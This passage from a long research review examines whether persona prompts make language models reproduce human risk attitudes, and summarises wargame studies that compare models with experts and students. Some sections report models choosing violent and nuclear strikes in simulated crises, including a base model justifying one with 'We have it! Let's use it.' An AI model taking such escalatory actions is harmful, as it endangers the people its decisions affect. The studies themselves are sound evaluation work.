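| Takes the safe, sure option | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Leans toward the safer option | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Wants the highest average payoff | 0.33 | 0.94 |
| Takes the bolder option only when it pays on balance | 0.57 | 0.94 |
| Weighs risk and safety about equally | 0.70 | 0.89 |
| Sees risk as worthwhile, leans toward the bolder option | 1.40 | 0.45 |
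| Sees moderate risk as worthwhile, leans toward the bolder option | 1.43 | 0.39 |
| Goes for the bold, high-reward option | 1.46 | 0.12 |
| *764 people, without a persona* | *0.74* | *0.53* |

The order of the texts is sensible, but the sizes of their effects are not what a user would expect. "Leans toward the safer option" suggests a mild preference, but every run with that text stayed at location 1 in every round and never earned more than one point. A text describing someone who wants the highest average payoff should give a θ of 1, the risk-neutral value, but it gave 0.33. Okada and colleagues ended up using that text as their risk-averse persona.

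None of the texts produced a θ between 0.70 and 1.40. A person with a θ of 1 is less than one standard deviation bolder than the average participant, so many real people probably fall in this gap. To simulate one of them, a user would have to search for new wording and could check it only against that person's own results on the task.

The texts also changed how quickly the model learned. The text about weighing risk and safety equally brought θ close to the human average, but the model's learning rate was 0.89, compared with 0.53 for people. With the boldest text, it fell to 0.12. Some of this variation may come from the fitting method, because the learning rate is hard to estimate for a player who always goes to the far end. If the effect is real, a prompt that makes a simulated commander bolder may also make him slower to react to bad news.

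The wording of the persona also matters. In a smaller trial, statements based on the Big Five moved θ only between 0.07 and 0.92, so they never made the model risk-seeking, much as Hartley and colleagues found with GPT-4o. Statements about risk itself moved θ between 0 and about 1.35.

None of the experiments in this section tests whether a prompt can match one person's measured risk attitude. Okada and colleagues come closest, since they gave people and prompted models the same task and fitted the same parameters to both. But they chose personas on either side of the human average and did not try to match any of the 764 participants. Among the studies of ordinary people, the lottery study tested the strength of risk attitudes only for groups. Toubia and colleagues' digital twins had each person's answers to questions about risk, yet every twin took the safer option in the Allais problem.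 Researchers have given simulated wargame players labels such as "pacifist" or "aggressive sociopath", which specify only the direction of a risk attitude, not its strength.

Okada and colleagues' data would allow a proper test. Researchers could adjust the prompt until the model's θ matched one participant's on half of the rounds, then compare the two on the other half. Repeating the comparison on a task with different stakes would show whether the match was specific to predators and points.

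### Risky decisions in pairs

Okada and colleagues' main experiment tested how two players' risk attitudes combine. After playing alone, each player joined a partner for 60 rounds. Both chose a location in private, and the pair went to the midpoint. Half of the 800 simulated players had the risky persona, and the rest had the risk-averse or neutral one.

| Average of fitted values | People | Llama 3.3 70B with personas |
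|---|---|---|
| Risk attitude (θ) | 0.76 | 0.96 |
| Learning rate | 0.56 | 0.63 |
| Weight on the partner's preference | 0.34 | 0.21 |
| Players who gave the partner no weight or moved away | 22% | 42% |

The weight on the partner is more informative than the difference in θ, which means little because it depends on how many risky personas the researchers included. The weight is 0 for a player who ignores the partner and 1 for a player who goes wherever the partner seems likely to go.

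In both the human and the simulated pairs, the cautious and bold partners moved toward each other. But among people the bold partner moved further, by 0.54 of a location compared with 0.34 for the cautious one, while in the simulation the cautious partner moved further, by 0.67 compared with 0.36. People also responded when their partner had just moved toward them, but the simulated players showed no detectable response. Crisis bargaining depends on each side answering the other's last move, so a simulation could produce a plausible compromise without representing how the parties reached it. These results come from a single model, released in 2024.

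### The neutrality gap

A prompt that set the right level of risk could also change other traits. In *Persona Following Is Not Selective Control*, Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether models have selective control, meaning that changing one trait in a persona prompt changes only the behaviour that trait should affect.

Their main example pairs risk with colour. One question asks which of two sales regions the user would take on, with equal expected sales but different variability. Another asks whether the user would choose a vivid tangerine phone case or a muted pewter one. The researchers switched the user between risk-seeking and risk-averse and checked whether the choice of phone case changed as well.

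They did this under three conditions. The bare prompt gives no information about colour. The directional prompt adds a preference, such as a strong liking for muted finishes. The neutral prompt states that the user has no consistent leaning. With the bare prompt, a change in colour is not necessarily an error, because adventurous people may prefer brighter things. The neutral prompt rules out that explanation, and it names no colour that a model could simply pick to pass the test.

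To measure the change, Ren and colleagues used total variation distance, which is half the sum of the differences between two sets of probabilities. If a risk-seeking user chooses tangerine 75% of the time and a risk-averse one 35% of the time, the distance is

½ × (|0.75 − 0.35| + |0.25 − 0.65|) = 0.40

With only two options, this is just the difference between the two probabilities of choosing tangerine. The researchers counted a case as shifted if the distance was above 0.15. Some invented figures show how the measure works:

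| Information about colour | Risk-seeking user chooses tangerine | Risk-averse user chooses tangerine | Distance | Shifted? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 20% | 0.70 | Yes |
| Prefers muted colours | 2% | 1% | 0.01 | No |
| No preference | 75% | 35% | 0.40 | Yes |
| No preference | 80% | 80% | 0 | No |

The last row passes even though the user nearly always chooses tangerine. A person with no colour preference does not have to choose each case half the time, but their choice should not change with their attitude to risk.

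The main test used 477 cases, some pairing risk with colour and others pairing patience with preferences about sound. Each prompt also carried an extra instruction that Ren and colleagues had selected for that model in earlier trials. The results for five open models were:

| Model | Shifted when the prompt stated a preference | Shifted when the prompt declared no preference |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 1.3% | 37.7% |
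| Qwen3-32B | 3.6% | 52.0% |
| Mistral-24B | 0% | 59.7% |
| OLMo-2-32B | 1.7% | 60.4% |
| Gemma-2-27B | 1.7% | 76.3% |

Ren and colleagues call the difference between the two columns the neutrality gap. It does not depend on the 0.15 threshold, because 27% to 60% of the neutral cases shifted by more than 0.50. The 477 cases reuse only 40 questions, but on 160 newly written questions the share that shifted was 51% to 81%. The shifts were also systematic, since cases that shifted under both the bare and the neutral prompts moved in the same direction 1,237 times out of 1,240. Declaring no preference did not remove the model's existing association between risk and colour.

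The gap varied with the traits. When the choice was between equally intense red and blue, OLMo-2 and Qwen3 hardly shifted, but Gemma-2 still shifted on more than 80% of the questions.

Stating a preference stabilised the colour choice, but it could weaken the trait the researcher wanted to study. In one set of tests, telling OLMo-2 that the user liked muted colours cut its response to the risk description to about a quarter of its original size. The model apparently also applied the preference for muted things to its business decisions.

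An investment task shows how these shifts can distort a result. Ren and colleagues offered the simulated user two funds, one more volatile than the other, with brochures in colours assigned at random. They specified in the prompt that the user had no colour preference. When the volatile fund had the vivid brochure, risk-seeking users chose it 95.0 percentage points more often than risk-averse users did, averaged over the five models. Swapping the colours reduced this apparent effect of risk attitude by 25.5 points, to 69.5.

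Individual models differed widely from this average. The distortion was 53.6 points for OLMo-2, 49.9 for Qwen3 and 25.6 for Gemma-2, but only 1.6 for Qwen2.5 and −3.2 for Mistral. Qwen3 and Gemma-2 correctly reported that the user had no colour preference at least 97% of the time, and the models overall correctly identified the more volatile fund in 99% of checks, so the affected models had not simply misread the task. Asking a model to repeat its persona is therefore a poor way to check that the persona controls its choices.

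Ren and colleagues also studied attention, the mechanism language models use to draw on earlier text while processing later text, to find where the influence enters. When they blocked attention from the question and its options back to the risk description, the average distance fell by 72% to 88%, depending on the model, but the models also lost nearly all of their intended response to risk. Blocking only the most influential fifth of the connections cut the average distance from 0.33 to 0.10 and still removed about half of the intended response. A stated colour preference works differently. The model still processes the risk description, but the preference pushes it so strongly toward one option that the description can no longer change the outcome.

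Neither rewording the declaration nor using longer life stories reliably solved the problem. The most successful instruction limited the risk trait to decisions about risk or money and gave the user "ordinary, understated preferences" for everything else. In ten-turn conversations, it reduced the shifts in all eight of the larger models that Ren and colleagues tested through company interfaces, including GPT-5.5. However, it kept the shifts below a strict limit at every check in only three of those models. The instruction also doesn't achieve neutrality, because it replaces having no preference with a preference for understated things.

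All eight larger models shifted when the prompt said nothing about the second trait, but the researchers tested the neutral declaration only on models with up to 32 billion parameters, and larger models may do better with it. The study also had no human comparison, so it measures how well prompts control the models, not how closely the models resemble real people.

The same problem could arise when simulating a commander who must choose between a blockade and an air strike, although these experiments did not test such a choice. A researcher might make him more risk-seeking to see whether he would still prefer the blockade, and unintentionally change how much he trusts his allies or his intelligence reports. Stating in the prompt that his trust in them is average might not prevent this.

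### Leader personas in a simulated hospital

A persona can also make a simulated leader seem more reliable than it is. In *Consistent but Biased*, Bai, Zhang and Wang (2026) simulated a spine surgery department whose chair has the final say, as a head of government might in a crisis. Seven simulated staff members discussed 20 published cases of degenerative cervical myelopathy, a condition in which worn neck bones and discs press on the spinal cord. Each patient's reports stayed the same in every run, and only the prompts for the chair and the deputy changed, making the chair autocratic, avoidant or consultative, or leaving it without a persona.

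| Chair | Operate now | Surgery planned now or later | All three runs agreed | Agreement expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No persona | 57% | 100% | 50% | 25% |
| Consultative | 52% | 100% | 40% | 25% |
| Autocratic | 93% | 100% | 85% | 81% |
| Avoidant | 2% | 88% | 90% | 86% |

The autocratic and avoidant personas moved the decision to opposite extremes. In a smaller check, switching to a different model changed the share of decisions to operate at once by only 3 to 20 points, so the persona mattered more than the model. The personas mostly affected timing, since nearly every chair planned surgery eventually. The avoidant chair was instructed to prefer treatment without surgery, but it chose that in only 3% of runs and ordered more tests in 95%. A prompt for a cautious president could likewise produce delay when the user expected restraint.

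At first sight, these two personas also reduced noise, meaning variation between runs of the same case. Bai and colleagues show that most of this improvement is an effect of the bias. The autocratic chair chose immediate surgery in 56 of 60 runs. If every run had been a random draw with those odds, with no attention to the patient, three runs would have agreed about 81% of the time:

(56/60)³ + (4/60)³ ≈ 0.81

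The actual figure of 85% is only slightly higher. Fleiss's kappa, a measure of agreement that corrects for chance, was 0.31 without a persona, 0.20 with the autocratic chair and 0.31 with the avoidant one. If a simulated general recommends an air strike in nine runs out of ten, the prompt may therefore be the cause, and the consistency is not evidence that the recommendation depends on the situation. Changing the situation and seeing whether the recommendation also changes would help test this.

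One patient, a 75-year-old man with difficulty walking, had signs of excess fluid in the brain and pressure on the spinal cord. The chair without a persona reached three different conclusions in three runs. The autocratic chair chose the same neck operation each time and never mentioned the fluid. The man's real surgeons had also performed that operation, but his walking kept getting worse, and he later needed a shunt to drain the fluid. Bai and colleagues do not treat the published decisions as correct answers. They define bias as a shift away from the decisions of the chair without a persona, so the study can't show which chair made the best decisions or resembled a real surgeon.

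The personas in the main experiment consisted of rules of conduct, such as an instruction to decide quickly and reject objections. Bai and colleagues also wrote versions that described only the chair's personality. The autocratic version described someone whose self-esteem depends on being right and who tends to stop weighing evidence after forming a view. With these descriptions, the autocratic persona had 57% of its original effect on immediate surgery, and the avoidant persona had 76%.

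The personality descriptions did not reproduce the worst behaviour. With rules of conduct, the autocratic chair left 72% of the warning signs in the case reports unaddressed, and only 40% of its plans included a fallback. With the personality description, it left 50% unaddressed, the same as the chair without a persona, and every plan had a fallback. Bai and colleagues suggest that safety training may be one reason, because ignoring warning signs and omitting fallbacks would break the norms of good medical practice. Profiles of foreign leaders usually describe traits and beliefs, much like the personality descriptions here. A simulation built from such a profile might decide as quickly as the real leader but take more care over warnings and fallback plans.

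## Wargames played by both human experts and models

The hospital simulation did not include real surgeons for comparison with the simulated ones. In a wargame, researchers can make this kind of comparison by running the same crisis with people and with models and counting how often each group escalates. A difference between the counts is direct evidence that the models are biased toward or away from escalation. Few studies do this. *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026), a study of eight models bargaining over Greenland, lists the lack of human players as a limitation and recommends that policy students or experts play the same game.

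### A crisis in the Taiwan Strait

The most detailed comparison is *Human vs. Machine*, by Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024). They ran a new wargame with 214 national security experts in 48 teams, and had three OpenAI models simulate teams in the same game. The experts came from universities, intelligence agencies, the armed forces and government. (The conference version that Lamparth and colleagues published covers 107 of them.)

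The participants play deputy cabinet officials advising the US president in 2026. Small Chinese militia boats are manoeuvring dangerously around an American aircraft carrier group near the Taiwan Strait, and one has fired light weapons at a US helicopter. The president's priorities, in order, are to protect American service members, limit damage to the ships and avoid escalating the crisis. The carrier group has a new AI defence system that can choose targets and fire by itself or leave the firing to a human.

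In the first move, the team can select any number of seven orders, from holding fire at all costs to firing at nearby Chinese vessels with any weapon. In the second, the president has used the AI system, whatever the team advised, and it has killed Chinese crew members. The team then selects from 14 responses, such as diplomacy, cyber operations, a military draft and an attack. Every team faces the same second move, which makes the teams easy to compare. But an aggressive first move therefore has no consequences, so the game can't show how one side's escalation provokes the other's.

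Lamparth and colleagues randomly varied the AI system's accuracy, the crew's training, and whether China sought to escalate or to preserve the status quo after the deaths. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o each simulated ten teams of six players in all eight combinations, for 80 games per version of the prompt. In every prompt, the researchers asked the model to imitate human players as accurately as possible and described each player's background, including age and experience. In the main comparison, the model wrote about 1,050 words of discussion for each move before choosing the team's actions.

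| Model | Actions chosen about as often as by people (of 21) | Actions it favoured more than people did |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 16 | Hold fire unless fired upon; increase defence production; activate the reserve or draft |
| GPT-4 | 10 | Hold fire unless fired upon; let the AI choose targets but not fire; increase defence production; domestic intelligence |
| GPT-4o | 9 | Hold fire unless fired upon; let the AI choose targets but not fire; increase defence production; clandestine operations |

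These counts tend to overstate agreement. A match means only that the difference was not statistically significant, and with 48 human teams the test misses some large differences. For an action that about half the teams choose, a gap of less than about 18 percentage points would count as a match. The counts also give every action the same weight, although firing on Chinese boats matters far more than gathering domestic intelligence.

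The weighting matters because someone who chose the model that matched people on the most actions would choose GPT-3.5, which was also the most confrontational of the three. Out of every 100 games, it ordered fire at Chinese vessels in 23 more than either GPT-4 or GPT-4o, allowed the AI system to fire by itself in about 18 more, and activated the reserve or draft in over 50 more.

Lamparth and colleagues also plotted the teams' full sets of answers and found that people and models overlapped considerably. This is weak evidence of realism because the plot included randomly generated answers, and almost any sensible teams would look similar next to those. The responses to details that the researchers varied are better evidence. The experts and all three models chose differently depending on China's posture, but not on the AI system's accuracy. Only GPT-3.5 responded to the crew's training,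 which had no detectable effect on the experts.

The study's results on escalation are mixed. In the first move, all three models were more inclined than the experts to hold fire unless fired upon, which is a form of restraint. But GPT-4 and GPT-4o were also more willing than the experts to let the AI system choose targets, which could cause accidental escalation if it chose wrongly. The second move showed no clear pattern. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) summarises the study as finding that models were significantly more aggressive than people, which is a stronger claim than these results support.

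GPT-3.5 fired at Chinese vessels in 17 more games out of 100 when the briefing included the president's three priorities, even though one of them was to avoid escalation. GPT-4 became 24 percentage points less likely to choose each of two options for holding fire. The models may have given most weight to the first priority, protecting American lives. All the experts received the priorities, so we can't tell whether people would have reacted the same way. Goals that sound cautious may not make a simulation more cautious, so users who add a leader's stated goals to a prompt should check how they affect the simulation's use of force.

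### Discussion without disagreement

The simulated teams discussed the crisis very differently from the real ones. Each simulated player usually spoke once, in a few sentences, and rarely responded to the others except to agree. In one GPT-4 game, the deputy secretary of state preferred to hold fire no matter what, then immediately conceded that this might not be practical. The main exception was a brief debate about the AI system's accuracy. Lamparth and colleagues call this a "farcical harmony", and it persisted even when they told the models to make the players disagree more. The discussions improved with GPT-4 and GPT-4o, so the researchers expected later models to do better.

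The models still made more aggressive choices when they wrote a discussion first than when they chose directly. This brought GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 closer to the experts but made GPT-4o more aggressive than the experts. All three models also chose more actions after a discussion, which took them further from the experts.

These two changes may be partly the same. The aggressiveness score is the number of aggressive actions minus the number of de-escalatory ones, divided by the total number of actions. In the second move, 12 of the 14 options count as aggressive, including defending, deterring and gathering foreign intelligence. Only diplomacy and economic incentives count as de-escalatory. If a team chooses only those two, the difference before dividing is −2. Adding defence, foreign intelligence and cyber operations raises it to +1. A longer list of actions therefore tends to score as more aggressive.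 But the discussion also made the models less likely to choose passive orders in the first move, such as holding fire at all costs, so the scoring does not fully explain the change.

One possible remedy is to give each player a separate copy of the model instead of having one model write everyone's lines. Shao (2026) tried this in *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task*, using a logic puzzle in which people decide which of four cards to turn over to test a rule. Shao took 100 real groups that had discussed the puzzle and replaced each participant with an AI agent that started from that person's first answer. The agents ran on DeepSeek V4-Flash, either in chat mode or in a mode that reasons before answering.

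The agents agreed far more often than the people did. All the members ended with the same answer in 51% of the human groups, 85% of the chat groups and 96% of the reasoning groups. These figures cover only the 45 groups where every real participant had spoken, because a person who never posts can keep an old answer on record, which makes human groups look more divided than they are.

Shao then hid the agents' messages from one another. Agreement in chat mode fell from 87% to 31%, so those agents had mostly been following each other. In reasoning mode, agreement fell only from 100% to 91%, which suggests that copies of the same model tend to reach the same conclusion even when they can't communicate. A simulated cabinet could be unanimous for either reason, even if a separate copy of the model plays each minister.

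The agreement was also a poor sign that the answer was right. When Shao replaced the puzzle's usual letters and numbers with everyday words such as "maple" and "candle", 99% of the reasoning groups still agreed on an answer, but 74% of all reasoning groups agreed on a wrong one. A president who asked six simulated advisers about a new kind of crisis could get one confident recommendation that a real group would have questioned.

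Other evidence on whether models conform is mixed. In *The Social Laboratory* (2025), separate agents based on a very small model, Llama 3.2 3B, drifted towards agreement across 362 debates without being told to. But *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026) found that on tasks models could solve reliably, they went along with a group only 10% of the time, compared with 32% for people facing a unanimous group in Solomon Asch's 1951 experiment. Each model conformed most on the tasks that models found hardest. Crisis decisions rarely have an answer that a model can verify, so they may be more like the hard tasks.

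Real players also disagree for reasons that have little to do with the problem they are discussing. Cohen points out that a model never arrives at a wargame with a grudge against the facilitator or a preference for certain players. Such feelings affect real crisis meetings too, and a list of each player's age and career does not convey them.

### Pacifists and sociopaths

In the most important test of persona prompts, Lamparth and colleagues described all the simulated players as "strict pacifists" in some games and as "aggressive sociopaths" in others. The description made no statistically significant difference to the actions any of the three models chose in either move. Changing the mix of the players' ages, genders and careers made no significant difference either.

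With 80 games per version, a difference of more than about 15 percentage points would usually be significant. The sample could therefore miss small effects, but teams of real pacifists and real sociopaths would surely differ by much more than 15 points on whether to fire at Chinese boats.

The labels described the players making the decisions, although Payne's later paper describes this result as a failure to represent differences between opponents. The result is therefore more serious for anyone who wants to simulate a particular strategist. A model that makes the same choices for a team of pacifists as for a team of sociopaths has little chance of representing the much smaller difference between two real admirals.

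The game's setup may explain much of the failure. One model wrote the lines of all six players and then chose the team's actions, so the labels described characters in the dialogue, not the decision-maker. In the simulated hospital, by contrast, the persona described the chair who made the final decision, and it strongly affected the outcome.

The rest of the prompt could also have weakened the labels' effect. Each player had an official role, such as deputy secretary of defence, and a long briefing followed the personal descriptions. A model told to imitate real people as accurately as possible might reasonably generate much the same advice for a deputy secretary of defence whatever his temperament, or treat six sociopaths holding these jobs at once as unrealistic.

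Safety training is a less convincing explanation, because it could stop a model from acting as an aggressive sociopath but would not discourage it from acting as a pacifist. If safety training were the only cause, the pacifist teams should still have been gentler than ordinary ones.

The models' age may also matter, since the laboratory experiments described above show that a short text can greatly shift a single model's risk attitude. But the decision in those experiments was much simpler, with no teammates and no president to obey.

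Human teams did seem to have lasting differences in temperament. Lamparth and colleagues classed each team's choices in each move as aggressive or de-escalatory and looked at how often the second move was aggressive:

| Players | After an aggressive first move | After a de-escalatory first move | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 94% | 65% | 29 |
| GPT-3.5 | 98% | 85% | 13 |
| GPT-4 | 99% | 73% | 26 |
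| GPT-4o | 100% | 86% | 14 |

A cautious first move predicted an expert team's second move better than it predicted GPT-3.5's or GPT-4o's. The 65% figure has a margin of about 14 points either way, so GPT-4 may have been as consistent as the experts. Consistency within a game doesn't show that a model is following a persona, since GPT-4 came close to the experts on this measure but still played pacifists and sociopaths alike.

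It is unclear whether anyone has repeated the pacifist and sociopath test with models from 2025 or 2026, or with a separate model for each player, so we don't know whether current models would still ignore such labels in a wargame. Shao's results suggest that using separate copies might not be enough to keep each player's views distinct. Those agents started from real participants' answers, but kept them to the end only 35% of the time in chat mode and 17% in reasoning mode. This may not apply to wargames, because changing one's mind about a logic puzzle is often sensible, while a pacifist's objection to firing first is not a mistake for the other players to correct.

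A rerun could find the cause by recording each simulated player's private vote before and after the discussion. If the sociopaths vote to fire at first but not afterwards, the discussion is overriding the persona. If they vote for restraint from the start, either the label isn't affecting the model or the official role is outweighing it. If they still want to fire after the discussion but the team doesn't fire, the problem is how the system combines their views. The researchers should also run the test with a single model writing every part, to see how much the separate copies help.

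### Newer models and student groups

*LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik and colleagues, 2026) compared much newer models with students rather than experts. The students took part in four simulations in graduate policy and business programmes in the United States. The simulations covered the Middle East, the dispute between the US and China over Taiwan, the Arctic, and the response to an American wildfire.

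Each group of students represented one country or organisation. In each round it made one economic, one security and one political choice, with three to six options for each. The wildfire simulation had one round and the others had two. The researchers then gave six models the same background material and options, and counted how often each model chose exactly what the students had chosen:

| Model | First round (63 student choices) | Second round (45 student choices) |
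|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 | 54.0% | 33.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 53.3% | 26.2% |
| Mistral 3 | 47.6% | 15.6% |
| ChatGPT 5.2 | 46.0% | 33.3% |
| Qwen 3.5-Plus | 31.7% | 26.7% |
| Grok 4.1 | 25.4% | 22.5% |

With three to six options, random guessing would be right between 17% and 33% of the time. Four of the models therefore clearly beat guessing in the first round, but none clearly did in the second. The samples are small, so Gemini's 54.0% has a margin of error of about 12 points, and probably more because each group of students made several of the choices.

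Solopova and colleagues conclude that models diverge from people as a scenario becomes more complex. That may be true, but their design offers a simpler explanation for the fall in agreement between rounds. The second round left out the wildfire simulation, which had the highest agreement of the four. If Gemini had matched all 18 wildfire choices, its first-round agreement in the other three simulations would have been only 36%, barely above its 33% in the second round. It probably matched fewer than 18, in which case the missing simulation explains less of the fall.

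The other explanation is that the models had less information. The students learned and discussed the results of the first round before making their second choices. With the prompt printed in the paper, one model must decide for every country in both rounds in a single reply, so it has to choose its second move without knowing what the others did in the first. People would probably also have struggled to match the students' choices under those conditions.

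Exact agreement is also a strict measure. In the Taiwan simulation, the students playing the United States imposed sanctions on members of the Chinese Communist Party, the mildest economic option. Claude chose the next mildest, pressing allies to limit trade with China, while Grok cut exports of semiconductor technology by half. Both choices count equally as misses. A second group of students might well have chosen differently from the first, but only one group played each country, so we don't know how much agreement to expect between people.

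The models agreed with one another slightly more than with the students. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for the agreement expected by chance, was 0.41 among the six models and 0.39 when the students were included. That drop understates the difference, because adding the students creates only 6 new pairs alongside the existing 15. If alpha is treated as an average over pairs, it would be about 0.34 for the pairs that include the students. So even when several companies' models give a user the same advice, people might still disagree with it.

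#### Severity and escalation

The instructors who designed the simulations had rated the severity of each option on a six-level scale. Every model chose significantly more severe actions in the second round than in the first. The effect was largest for Mistral and smallest for Qwen. The students' choices also became moderately more severe, so the models' increase alone is not evidence of an escalation bias.

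Severity in this study also differs from escalation. In the Taiwan simulation, the most severe diplomatic option for the United States was to lift all trade restrictions and tariffs on Chinese goods, and the least severe was a phone call. The scale measures how big a step is, so a country could receive a higher severity score by becoming much more conciliatory. To measure escalation, the researchers would have to score hostile and friendly actions separately.

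Solopova and colleagues interpret the increase as an adaptation to changing events. This is unlikely for the models, because the printed prompt gives them no new events between the rounds. The models may have followed the pattern of most crisis stories, in which a second round would be more dramatic than the first, or the second round may have offered more severe options.

#### Cooperative explanations

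The models also had to justify each choice, and Solopova and colleagues used GPT-4o to classify the arguments. The most common main argument, strategic stability and avoiding escalation, appeared in 34% to 38% of explanations, depending on the model. Economic interests came next, at 17% to 21%, followed by cooperation with allies and institutions, at 12% to 16%. The models rarely justified a choice in openly adversarial terms.

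The researchers conclude that all six models reason in a cooperative way, but this conclusion depends on how they group the arguments. Their own scheme lists stability, which includes deterrence and the balance of power, and economic interests as strategic rather than cooperative, and these two categories made up more than half of the main arguments. The study also doesn't compare the models' explanations with the students' explanations, which might have been just as diplomatic. Real governments often present coercive policies as efforts to preserve stability, so a simulated leader who talks this way may still be realistic.

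Each model was instructed to act as an experienced geopolitical analyst at a think tank and to make decisions for all the countries. The prompt did not describe the students or name a leader to imitate. The study therefore shows how closely newer models match groups of students by default. It does not test whether a model can follow a persona, or whether a persona prompt would have brought the models closer to the students.

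### An AI-run Russia

Experts can also play against a model and judge how well it represents someone else. *Playing the Adversary* (Wolfe, 2026) describes a game that the National Security Institute at George Mason University held in November 2025. Fifteen defence attachés and senior military representatives from 12 NATO countries played against a Russia run by what the report calls ChatGPT 4.0. The crisis began when a Russian drilling platform, escorted by warships, anchored in waters near Svalbard where Norway has exclusive economic rights.

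The AI's prompt set out Russian priorities and weighted different institutions, with Putin's regime weighted most heavily. It also included a penalty for escalation, based on the risks of NATO retaliation, Chinese disapproval and unrest at home. A game master checked the AI's moves for obvious errors but did not rewrite them.

The attachés and four outside specialists on Russia found much of the AI's behaviour realistic. When Norway tried to board the platform, the AI sent armed coast guard vessels to block the approach, protested to the UN, banned exports of Arctic crude oil and released staged footage that presented Norway as the aggressor. The attachés then disagreed, as real allies might, about whether to keep up the pressure or hold back.

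But the specialists thought the AI was too measured. It raised the pressure step by step, while they expected a real Russian leadership to alternate between restraint and sudden, disproportionate moves. It never made a nuclear threat, whereas models playing against each other did so in 95% of simulated crises, according to King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026). It also did not use the personal, coercive contacts between heads of state that the specialists associated with Russian crises.

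Wolfe attributes this caution mainly to the prompt. The escalation penalty rewarded restraint, and the prompt named Putin but did not describe his tolerance for risk or what might provoke him. The result is weak evidence about whether a model could imitate Putin's risk attitude if given a good description of it, but it does suggest that a simulation can be less aggressive than the person it imitates. NATO planners who practised only against such a cautious opponent could be unprepared for a sudden escalation.

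Wolfe suggests adding a profile of the leader's risk tolerance and personal triggers, so that a perceived humiliation, for example, would make the simulated Russia much bolder. The prompt already allowed small adjustments, such as adding 0.1 to the defence ministry's weight after a NATO attack, but these hardly changed the AI's behaviour. Larger adjustments would probably have more effect, but if the researchers choose sizes that satisfy the specialists, the specialists' approval will no longer be independent evidence that the simulation is accurate.

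The AI also made factual mistakes, though its strategy was convincing. It justified a safety zone around the platform with a 1974 maritime treaty that, as the Latvian attaché pointed out, does not provide for such zones. It also offered Poland better terms for liquefied natural gas, which Russia does not sell there. The NATO Joint Warfare Centre's *From Strategy to Code* (2025) reports a similar problem in a separate experiment that month. When AI played an entire wargame by itself, the story was coherent but there were critical failures in procedure.

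No human team played Russia in Wolfe's game, so the attachés and specialists had to compare the AI with their own idea of what Russia would do. A human red team, which plays the adversary, would have given them a firmer comparison, but its players would still differ from the real leadership. In AFCEA's *Next-Gen Lab Uses Advanced AI and Wargaming To Evolve Warfighting Strategies*, Kevin Mather, who helps lead a wargaming laboratory at Johns Hopkins University, considers it hard for a model to replicate Americans playing an adversary and much harder for it to replicate the adversary. A model that matched an American red team perfectly would also reproduce any mistakes the team made about Russia.

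## Wargames played by models alone

Letting language models play every side of a wargame is much cheaper than recruiting experts. Such a game has no human players and no target person, so it can't measure escalation bias or individual fidelity. But it can show how a model tends to behave by default, and sometimes whether that tendency is strong enough to override the character in a persona prompt.

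### Eight nations, five models

In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) set eight simulated nations against one another for 14 turns, each representing a day. Each nation was named after a colour and had a short description of its history and goals, loosely based on real countries. Some wanted to change the world order and others to preserve it. In each game, one model played all eight nations, and GPT-3.5 described the consequences of each turn. The prompts said that the models' actions would have real-world consequences and did not mention a simulation.

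The models chose among 27 actions, ranging from trade agreements to a nuclear attack. Each nation could take up to three actions per turn and send unlimited messages. In the neutral scenario, nothing had happened before the first turn. In the second scenario, one nation had already invaded another, and in the third, one had launched a cyberattack on another. The researchers tested five models, running ten games with each model in each scenario.

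They sorted the actions into six categories of severity, numbered 1 to 6, and gave an action in category x a score of

2^x − 4

De-escalation therefore scores −2, a status-quo action 0, posturing 4, non-violent escalation 12, violent escalation 28 and a nuclear action 60. Suppose that in one turn Red takes one de-escalatory action, one act of posturing and one non-violent escalation. Its score is −2 + 4 + 12 = 14. If Purple launches a nuclear strike and the other six nations take only status-quo actions, the escalation score for the turn is the average over all eight nations:

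(14 + 60 + 6 × 0) / 8 = 9.25

The score combines how severe the actions are with how many there are, and 15 acts of posturing count as much as one nuclear strike. This matters a great deal for the results, shown here for the neutral scenario:

| Model | Violent actions per game | Nuclear actions per game | Nuclear share of all actions | Average escalation score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0 | 0 | 0% | 9.8 |
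| GPT-3.5 | 11.4 | 1.2 | 0.21% | 20.9 |
| Claude 2 | 0.2 | 0 | 0% | 4.8 |
| Llama-2-Chat | 6.0 | 0.4 | 0.20% | 4.4 |
| GPT-4-Base | 16.3 | 20.4 | 7.1% | 19.1 |

GPT-4 took no violent actions, while Llama-2-Chat took six per game. GPT-4 still had more than twice the escalation score because it took about three times as many actions in total. Its non-violent escalations account for only about 4 of its 9.8 points, so the rest must come from posturing. The violent and nuclear columns are a better guide than the score to which model is most likely to start a war.

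Nuclear actions were a small share of all actions, but GPT-3.5 averaged more than one per game in a scenario that began without a conflict. In one case, GPT-3.5, playing Red, attacked Purple because Purple had acquired nuclear weapons. GPT-4 and Claude 2 took no nuclear action in any of the three scenarios.

GPT-4-Base is a version of GPT-4 without the later training that teaches a model to follow instructions and avoid harm. It took about 20 nuclear actions per game, and once justified an attack by writing "We have it! Let's use it." The comparison with GPT-4 suggests that this training greatly reduces extreme actions, although GPT-4-Base also received less information about earlier turns. The training doesn't always prevent them, because GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-Chat had it and still took some extreme actions.

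Rivera and colleagues conclude that all five models escalate. Every model's average escalation score was above zero after the first turn, but this is weak evidence because a single act of posturing outweighs a de-escalatory one. Scores were also higher at the end of the games than at the start for every model and scenario, with GPT-3.5 rising from 10.15 to 26.02 in the neutral scenario, but most of these increases were not statistically significant. The evidence for arms races is clearer. Military capacity rose steadily with every model in every scenario, although the nations could have disarmed and would have gained political stability by doing so. In some games with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the escalation score also rose by more than half in a single turn.

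### Always playing Curtis LeMay

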